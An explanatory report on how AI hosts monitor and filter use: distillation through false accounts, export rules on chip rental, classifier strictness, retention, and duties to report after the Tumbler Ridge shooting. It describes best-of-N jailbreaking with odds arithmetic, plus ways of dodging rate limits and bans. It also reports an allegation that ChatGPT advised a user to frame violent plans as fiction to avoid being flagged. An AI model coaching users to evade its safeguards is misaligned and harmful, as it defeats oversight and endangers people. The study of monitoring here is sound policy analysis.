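In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 false accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

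Later counts were much higher. In June, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that Alibaba had used 25,000 false accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba's total for May to July was over 151 million exchanges. Either the traffic surged after the letter or the first count missed much of it, since a host can only count traffic from the false accounts it has found.

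The September report covers seven Chinese developers. For three of them, it gives enough detail to estimate how busy each account was:

| Developer | Period | Requests | False accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 850 |

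Many ordinary people send a chatbot six requests a day, so no rate limit that real customers would tolerate could have stopped Moonshot. Activity on Alibaba's accounts more closely resembled that of automated programming tools, which also have many legitimate users. Halving the rate limit would only have doubled the number of accounts needed, which costs a reseller little if it pays with stolen cards.

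Resale also means that the account holder may not know the user. Moonshot's requests in the table came from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model but received Claude's answers. Most of the accounts that sent these requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military and would never knowingly have accepted, wanted an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person.

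In another case, a single account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude to draft a grant application for research on live poxviruses.

Stealing a customer's key is a simpler way around the restrictions. The customer's software sends the key, which works like a password, with each request, so anyone who has it looks like the customer. Criminals who had stolen one company's key used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. The host's records would have shown that company as the user.

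Closing accounts one by one achieves little. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them together. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had exploited most. Such measures make false accounts harder to obtain, which probably helps more than lowering the rate limit.

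Vetting appears to have worked better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot buy. Zhipu, a developer known abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model. Strict controls on one model may therefore just send people to a less protected one.

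Anthropic gathered and interpreted this evidence itself. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported export controls against China. US agencies later made similar accusations. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a joint report by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies' report makes the general picture more credible, although they may have relied partly on the American companies' own data.

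Even a host that correctly accuses a foreign company of unauthorised distillation has few legal options. US export controls did not cover the practice as of June, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. Anthropic could close accounts for breaching its terms, and it asked the government for help.

### Companies that rent out chips

The host often rents its chips from another company, which can refuse a customer before any model runs. Ansari summarises a proposal by Egan and Heim to require providers of computing power to identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues see a wider role for these providers, which would also secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules.

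US export law already includes some of this. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), opened certain chip exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review. Applicants must describe how the buyer checks its customers to keep military and intelligence users from using the chips remotely. They must also list intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

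Those requirements apply when chips go to China. A Chinese company could also rent chips in a country such as Malaysia, and for years US export controls did not prevent this. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners use on an American server but cannot download. That view is hard to reconcile with the June order against Claude.

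A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade limits on chip shipments. Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of these places.

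Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. For a single chip, this measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For Nvidia's H100 that is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is about 760 chips.

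At 50% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about nine months to train the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights. By the same arithmetic, they could produce about 160 million 1,000-token answers a day, though the real figure would be lower. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still run a large chat service, though it would have far too few chips to train a frontier model.

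The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that work together as one. A company could presumably rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each one. Splitting the work this way would seriously hamper training but hardly affect inference.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. The operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which can be hard. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. But a customer that rents hundreds of chips signs a contract worth millions of dollars a year, so the operator has time and good reason to investigate.

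### Training customers and inference customers

Identifying customers is much easier for training than for inference.

| | Training customer | Inference customer |
|---|---|---|
| How many | A handful of companies at the frontier | Hundreds of millions of people, and a great deal of software |
| Typical purchase | Thousands of chips for weeks or months | Less than a second of one chip's time per answer |
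| How they sign up | A negotiated contract | An online form |
| Who sends the work | The customer's own engineers | Often a program, on behalf of people the host never meets |
| If the supplier refuses | Few others have enough chips | Another account, a reseller or an open-weight model |

A company that rents out chips would also struggle to notice distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report had been a 1,000-token answer from the hypothetical model, generating them all would have taken about 1,800 chip-hours, or 75 H100s for a day, compared with 5 million chip-hours to train the model. Real exchanges about programming can be far longer, but even at 100 times the length they would take less than 4% of the chip-hours used in training. They would also run on the host's machines, mixed in with everyone else's requests.

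Ansari argues that the duty to identify customers could in principle extend to inference, but that nobody has worked out how it would operate for huge numbers of small, automated requests. Privacy is also a bigger obstacle than it is for training, which involves only a few companies, because records of inference would show what each person asked a chatbot, including questions about an illness or a divorce.

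One compromise would be to require identity documents only from accounts that use a model heavily. That might have caught Alibaba's accounts at their busiest, but Moonshot's accounts, at six requests a day, would have looked like those of casual users.

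## Monitoring and filtering what users do

A host that knows little about an account's owner can still examine what the account sends. It can run safety classifiers during the conversation and use other software to search stored conversations for patterns, sometimes across many accounts. A few employees read some of what that software flags. Hosts also summarize what their users do in general. Only the live classifiers can stop an answer before the user sees it. The other checks mostly depend on stored records, which hosts often delete after a month.

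### How strict to make a filter

No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the host has to decide which kind of mistake it would rather make. A stricter setting misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones.

According to Anthropic, the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find flaws in a program, because the person asking could be a defender or an attacker. Beyond these, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

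The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because many of them get only one narrow kind of request past the classifier, and if the margin is wide, that request is probably harmless. A universal jailbreak, which makes the model give a whole class of harmful answers, would defeat the margin. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one for Fable 5, according to Anthropic, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

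Filters also block harmless users' requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In a small test that June, the website seconds0 gave 120 questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, but Fable 5's classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

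When the safeguards block a request, an Opus model answers it instead. The user gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can block more borderline requests. But this fallback complicates testing. In the benchmark results in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Opus models completed most of the tasks that triggered the safeguards, which probably lowered the scores. An inspector who tested Fable through the public service would also measure more than one model.

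Anthropic has since narrowed the filters, though a classifier it added in July flagged more harmless coding requests. For biology, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model instead fell by about 85%. Dangerous requests are presumably a tiny share of traffic, so most of the biology requests blocked in June were probably ones Anthropic later considered safe. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

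Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September. Some of this reduction came from a change in Anthropic's policy, which now let users look for software flaws but not develop exploits for them. Neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that the narrower filters miss.

Commercial pressure also affects how sensitive a filter is. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Customers notice when a filter blocks them by mistake, but a harmful request that gets through may never be discovered. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) points out that businesses depend on these filters without operating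 them, and that Anthropic sets their scope and sensitivity with no real public governance. A regulator would need to ask for the rate of mistaken blocks as well as the rate of missed harmful requests, because a filter could reduce its misses to zero by blocking every request.

Fable 5 launched with a hidden filter that made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier AI, without a fallback or a notice, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and made the filter visible (Fortune, 2026). Hidden filters are harder for users to object to, and an outside tester who had triggered this one might have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

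### Patterns across many requests

An attacker can sometimes beat a classifier by repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of such attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In practice the attempts resemble each other, so a filter that stops one will probably stop many of the rest, and the attacker may need far more than 300 tries. But software that compares requests could easily detect hundreds of near-copies from one account.

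Other misuse is spread across requests that each seem innocent. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from OpenAI in which each request looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that show up only across many requests. Software that reads each step separately could also miss some failures of the model itself, such as an AI agent carrying on with a task after the user has told it to stop.

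To analyse how people use one of its models, Google produces anonymised "shingles", a term that usually means short, overlapping runs of words. Two prompts that share many shingles are probably versions of the same text.

People then check some of what the software finds. By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the conversations the company retains from business customers under its rules for its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after software flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The log protects customers from snooping by staff. A regulator could also use it to check how often employees read conversations, without having to read the conversations itself.

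### How long hosts keep conversations

How far back a host or an investigator can look depends on the company, the product and the contract. The rules below come from OpenAI's developer documentation, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

| Service | What the host keeps to detect abuse | For how long | Main exceptions |
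|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface | Logs that may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; none of the content for customers with zero data retention, apart from suspected child abuse images |
| Google's Gemini interface for developers | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days | |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts from activity that classifiers flag as suspicious | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
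| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers, stored in the customer's environment | Up to 30 days | No human review for customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Projects for which the model's developer has approved zero retention |
| Claude Fable and Mythos on all platforms | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; temporary zero retention for some customers |

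An investigator could still find a request in the Gemini logs six weeks after it was made, but probably not in OpenAI's.

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps administrative logs of changes to a customer's users, access keys and settings. An investigator might therefore learn who changed a key but not what anyone used it to ask the model. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn a customer who was misusing the model.

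A bank can arrange for OpenAI to keep none of its employees' prompts, but this option, called zero retention, has never covered ChatGPT's consumer plans. If someone on a consumer plan asks ChatGPT about chest pain, the record normally lasts until they delete it.

### Zero retention and the strongest models

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it introduced a rule that traffic to these models would be kept for 30 days. According to Forrester, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for that traffic and allowed no opt-out. Customers who could not accept it had to use older Claude models. Most of Anthropic's consumer and business services already kept conversations, so the change mainly affected organisations that had arranged for theirs not to be kept.

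These included companies in regulated industries, which have legal or contractual limits on who may see their information. Resellers also handle the retained data differently. Google Cloud requires customers who use Fable 5 to let it share the data with Anthropic, while on Amazon Bedrock the data stays with AWS.

OpenAI responded with an alternative system called Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August. The customer either stores its conversations on infrastructure it controls or has OpenAI store them, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search across related conversations for misuse. If they find any, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI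 previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic announced a similar system in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends flags to the customer, whose staff review them, so no Anthropic employee has to read the flagged traffic.

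The new system, intended to reconcile privacy with monitoring, was due in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal business applications. The live classifiers still apply to these customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, but it monitors them less because it no longer keeps the stored record that it called necessary in June.

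Both systems move the evidence to the customer. This works well if a thief has stolen a company's key or an employee is misusing the model, because the company wants to know. It works less well if the company itself is misusing the model, since it would receive the warning and control the records. OpenAI can still act on an alert's category and severity, but it has to decide whether to suspend a customer without seeing what the customer wrote.

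A regulator would also have to look in more places. An Article 91 request goes to the model's provider, which would no longer have the conversations. Banks, hospitals and law firms would hold them in separate cloud accounts, and the regulator might need a legal request for each.

### Looking for one conversation in a million

Whoever holds the records, someone has to decide what to do with the conversations that a classifier flags, and most of these may be harmless if dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100, or one in a million, are dangerous. If its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will produce 99 true flags and about 100,000 false ones each day. A flagged conversation then has about a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous.

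The general formula is

share of flags that are true = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Because p is so small, the result depends almost entirely on f.

| Harmless conversations flagged | False flags a day | True flags a day | Share of flags that are true |
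|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 99 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

A perfect catch rate would add one true flag a day. Reducing the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 90,000 false ones.

If each flag took five minutes to review, the host would need more than 1,000 people working eight hours every day to find the 99 dangerous conversations. Reviewers who see 1,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one would probably become careless. Even if they wrongly confirmed only 1% of the harmless ones, they would pass on 1,000 false alarms a day along with the real cases.

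A second, slower classifier could check the flags before reviewers see them. If it kept 95% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 1,100 conversations, 94 of them dangerous, which a dozen people could handle. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both flag harmless conversations for containing the word "virus", the second will remove few of these false flags.

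The host can also look at accounts rather than single conversations. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 10 million accounts with ten each, and the host investigates only accounts with at least three flags. If mistakes were random, about one harmless account in 8 million would reach three flags, or roughly one a day across the whole service. But seconds0's results suggest that mistakes concentrate on certain subjects, so a biology teacher might quickly reach three flags. The threshold would also miss a dangerous user who asked only one revealing question.

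All of these rates are invented. A real host cannot measure its catch rate from its own traffic because it does not know about the cases it missed, but it could estimate the rate with test conversations it knows to be dangerous. A regulator with access to the service could do the same, although its test cases might not resemble what a skilled attacker would write.

### Duties to report

A false flag does far less damage when it leads to a weaker answer than when it leads to a report to the authorities. In Anthropic's early data for Fable, roughly 5% of conversations at most triggered a fallback. At that rate, 100 million daily conversations would produce 5 million fallbacks, and nobody would have to read any of those conversations. Reporting 5 million conversations a day to the authorities would be intolerable.

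Even at the example's much lower rate of 0.1%, a duty to report every flag would produce more than 36 million reports a year, of which about 36,000 would concern real danger. The authorities would have to sort the reports themselves, and they would hold the private conversations of many innocent people. Someone would then have to decide when a case justifies referral to the police.

Lawmakers could require hosts to report only cases that a human reviewer had confirmed. That would remove most false alarms, but hosts would need either a large review staff or a narrower classifier that misses more cases. The law would also have to avoid punishing hosts only for missed cases, because they would then report anything doubtful.

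A third option is to require hosts to report how many conversations they flagged, how many people reviewed the flags, how many flags those people confirmed, and what followed. These totals would not reveal anyone's conversations, but they would show whether a host had 1,000 flags for each reviewer or 100,000. Stein and colleagues' warning applies here, because a company that searches less thoroughly will report less misuse. Regulators would also need estimates of the share of misuse each host catches.

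### Summaries of what people ask

For questions about ordinary use, nobody needs to find a particular conversation. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having analysts read their chats. With further detail from *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries of this kind, it works as follows:

1. A language model describes each conversation in a few respects, such as its topic or the task, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
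2. Software converts one of these descriptions, such as the topic, into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and groups the conversations accordingly.
3. A model writes a summary of each group. The system discards groups with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model scores each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, to catch identifying details that got through.

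Analysts can then move from a broad category such as writing assistance to a narrow one such as help with a dark comedy. With a system like this, OpenAI could give a regulator a reasonable estimate of how many of last month's conversations were about medication doses, without anyone reading them.

It would be much less useful for finding rare dangers. A random sample of 1 million conversations from the earlier example would contain about one dangerous conversation. A full day's traffic would contain 100, but they would probably cover several subjects, so the rule that protects small groups of users could discard them all.

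Clio's privacy also depends on language models following their instructions. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses a stricter method, Urania, to study what people asked Google's image model Nano Banana to do. Urania relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. In its simplest form, the rule for each possible output is

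probability with your conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, including your conversation can change the probability of any published result by no more than about 11%. Someone who reads the results can therefore learn very little about whether you took part. The guarantee does not depend on a model removing every name, so it holds even if a malicious prompt tricks the model that writes the summaries.

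Differential privacy adds random noise, which hardly affects large groups but can hide small ones. A regulator could learn that a tenth of users ask for product photographs but might learn nothing reliable about a few dozen people who make forged passports. The host also runs the analysis and chooses the categories. Conversations under zero retention would probably be missing, so the summaries may describe use by the public better than use by banks and hospitals.

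### The privacy objection to mandatory monitoring

Monitoring queries exposes what members of the public type into a model. Monitoring a training run may instead show an inspector a company's valuable secrets, such as its model design, data sources and engineering methods, but the company has lawyers and can negotiate who sees them. The training data also includes text by members of the public, but inspectors can count the chip-hours used in training without reading it. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring queries is less developed than the technology.

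Monitoring conversations also produces far more false alarms than monitoring training runs. If regulators checked 50 large training runs a year with the same 0.1% false alarm rate, they would wrongly accuse a developer about once in 20 years. In the example above, the classifier wrongly flags 100,000 conversations every day. Many would come from people who ask about poisons, viruses or drugs because of their work or an illness, and they might stop asking if they thought a stranger would read the question.

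Requiring hosts to keep conversations would also create a store of data that others could try to obtain. Google said it would keep logs from paying users of the Gemini interface for 55 days, to detect abuse and make any required legal or regulatory disclosures. The programmer Simon Willison remarked that someone could apparently subpoena these logs. OpenAI has already had to respond to a demand from the New York Times for user data. Thieves might also try to steal stored conversations, and the longer a host keeps them, the more a break-in exposes.

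Critics of mandatory monitoring can also object to the compulsion. A hospital that dislikes a host's retention rules can now choose another host or an older model. If the law required every host to keep and search conversations, the hospital would lose that choice. A government could also extend a search for weapons instructions to other subjects, and changing a classifier's rules takes little work.

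Forrester suggests that government access may already be close, because Anthropic's 30-day retention period matches the 30 days in President Trump's executive order. This is weak evidence, since the order concerns the government's access to models before release and does not mention customers' conversations. OpenAI was also already keeping logs for 30 days.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that hosts already do most of this. Consumer chats are already on their servers, and a law could require protections that companies now offer voluntarily, such as a record of every time an employee opens a conversation. This argument is good for ChatGPT's consumer plans but weaker for customers with zero retention, because a mandate would create records that do not otherwise exist.

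In systems like OpenAI's, software searches the conversations and the company's staff see none of the text. That removes much of the intrusion, but a person can still lose an account because of a mistaken flag. Employees have a further worry, because their employer receives the full alert.

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is the size of the possible harm. If stored conversations helped to stop one biological attack, many people would consider a month's retention worthwhile. Anthropic's reports on false accounts and misuse suggest that monitoring does find serious cases. It is less likely to find the most careful attackers, who can run a downloaded model with no host to watch them. The benefit is therefore greatest for models that are much more capable than any available to download, and a law could limit retention to those, as Anthropic's own rule does.

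The privacy objection is strongest against a law that makes hosts hand flagged conversations to the state, because nearly all the people affected would be innocent. It is much weaker against a duty to run live classifiers on the most capable models and publish their error rates. A classifier can check each request in memory without storing it, so hosts could meet this duty while keeping a zero-retention policy, though the classifiers would then miss attacks that are visible only across many requests.

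## How what the host knows reaches the authorities

Most large hosts already search for dangerous conversations, but they rarely have to report what they find. US federal law allows, but does not require, companies that store people's messages to give those messages to the authorities without a warrant if they believe in good faith that an emergency puts someone at risk of death or serious injury. The main exception is suspected child sexual abuse material, which a company must report to a national clearing house once it becomes aware of it.

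| Channel | What sets it off | What the authority gets | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary referral | The host's staff judge a case serious enough | A user's identity and conversations | Cases below the host's own threshold |
| Warrant or court order | Police have a suspect, or a litigant has a claim | Whatever the host still holds | People nobody suspects yet |
| Incident report | A developer finds an event that meets a legal definition | An account of the event | Near misses, and events nobody noticed |
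| Published threat report | A company decides to publish | Selected cases, mostly anonymised | Whatever the company left out |
| Complaint | A user or business customer notices a problem | One outsider's experience | Harm whose victims don't know a model was involved |
| Whistleblower | An employee takes the risk of speaking | Inside knowledge, sometimes documents | Problems that no employee reports |

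Oversight of training depends less on anyone's judgement than incident reporting does. Developers plan and measure their training runs, so EU law can require them to give notice within two weeks of a run crossing a compute threshold. Incidents are unplanned, and the host may be the only party that knows one has happened.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people, five of them children, at the local secondary school, and killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without referring her to the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

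O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to go to the police.

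Software and reviewers had therefore done the hardest part of monitoring by picking out one future killer among hundreds of millions of users. But the information went no further because of a threshold OpenAI had set for itself.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Solomon learned from media reports that the company had not done so earlier, and summoned its senior safety staff to Ottawa, according to AFP's *Canada summons OpenAI over failure to report mass shooter*. They met on 24 February.

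The letter also disclosed that she had a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back missed it, and the company found it only after her name became public. OpenAI then passed the account to the police.

In September the magazine Mother Jones described conversations from the second account. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises the article, which does not describe its sources. The article alleges that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid being flagged again, and that it answered a question about an attack once she called it hypothetical. OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. If the article is right, some of the most serious evidence was in an account that no reviewer had seen, and a duty to report flagged users would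 not have covered it.

OpenAI had begun to change its referral criteria some months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of its automated systems' thresholds. The letter does not give the number of users OpenAI refers, so an outsider could not tell from it how much difference the new criteria made.

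Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have affected how they handled the guns, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

### What Canada has done since

Families of the victims sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia was preparing its own case by July, according to AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). By late September the province, survivors and witnesses were all suing for negligence. These cases could reveal more about the June 2025 decision than the letter did, because plaintiffs can ask a court to order disclosure of internal records.

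After the Mother Jones article, British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant a new law or a bill the government had already introduced (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

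That bill is C-34, introduced on 10 June. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains that it would create a Digital Safety Commission and place duties on social media and AI chatbot services. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The same would apply to suicide and self-harm. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines could reach C$20 million or 5%.

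Under Canada's Bill C-34, operators would have to describe any protocols they have for alerting law enforcement to a risk of death or serious injury, and publish how often they use them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's briefing *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill does not require anyone to call the police. Another law firm briefing, DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), contrasts this disclosure requirement with a duty to report incidents. The Commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

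If the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to publish its referral protocol, and officials could have questioned the threshold before anyone died. The bill would still have allowed OpenAI to close Van Rootselaar's account without telling anyone. ChatGPT would have had to offer her a crisis line if she had expressed an intention to hurt someone, but perhaps not if she had presented the plan as a story.

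On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments expected in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has yet to write the regulations that will determine much of the detail, including how many users a service needs before the law covers it. DLA Piper expects that some provisions may take years to come into force.

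### The argument over a duty to report

Supporters of a duty want Parliament, rather than the host, to set the rule for when an account is referred to the authorities. They argue that the host may be the only party that knows what a troubled person has told the model, since teachers, doctors and relatives see the person's behaviour but not the chats. The host also has reasons to stay silent, because referrals upset customers and attract publicity. OpenAI now says it would refer an account that it chose not to refer in 2025. The conversations in that account have not changed, so the outcome depended on a private rule that the company could rewrite without asking anyone.

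In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, written as ministers considered their response, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argued against using online harms law to regulate AI. Geist likens an AI chat to a text message, email or search query, because normally only the user and the company see it. Canada's previous online harms bill, which never passed, excluded private messages and did not generally require services to search for harmful content. The government had cited both limits as reasons the bill respected the Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

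A duty to identify dangerous users would almost inevitably require a company to analyse private conversations. Geist recalls that when the government floated mandatory monitoring and rapid reporting to police in 2021, critics warned that platforms would report too much lawful speech. He would prefer a law that requires companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Bill C-34 comes close to this, but it covers chatbots in the kind of online harms law he wanted to keep them out of. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on Charter rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

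The strength of Geist's objection depends on what triggers the duty to report. Reporting every classifier flag would overwhelm the police, but a duty that applied only after a human reviewer had banned someone for violent content would produce far fewer false alarms. Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 Canadians a year on this ground and one of them went on to attack somebody. The other 999 reports would seriously intrude on people who would never attack anyone, but a national police force could read 1,000 files.

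American law on child abuse material offers a partial model, because it requires companies to report what they find without requiring them to search. A similar rule here would meet part of Geist's objection. But an image of abuse is usually illegal whatever the sender intended, whereas a violent conversation may come from a novelist, a frightened teenager or someone trying to talk themselves out of an attack, who might stop talking if they expected a police visit.

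The effect of a reporting duty therefore depends largely on its threshold. A law that copied OpenAI's old test of credible and imminent planning would have changed nothing in this case, because the reviewers had already decided that the account did not meet it. To make a difference, Parliament would have had to set a lower threshold and accept more reports about harmless people. A duty to report only when a trained reviewer believes the user intends serious violence, with published counts of reviews and referrals, seems defensible.

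### Court orders and the New York Times case

When investigators use a warrant or court order to request records, they need to know whom or what to ask about. The RCMP already knew the shooter's name when it sought records from several platforms after the shooting. A spokesman said in September that every company that had received a request had complied.

A court can obtain only records that still exist, but it can order a host to stop deleting them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train models, and later argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its journalism. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted.

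The order, issued in a copyright case, covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid plans and much of the programming interface, but did not affect business customers with zero data retention. It overrode the deletion choices of hundreds of millions of people for more than four months, until OpenAI's obligation to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

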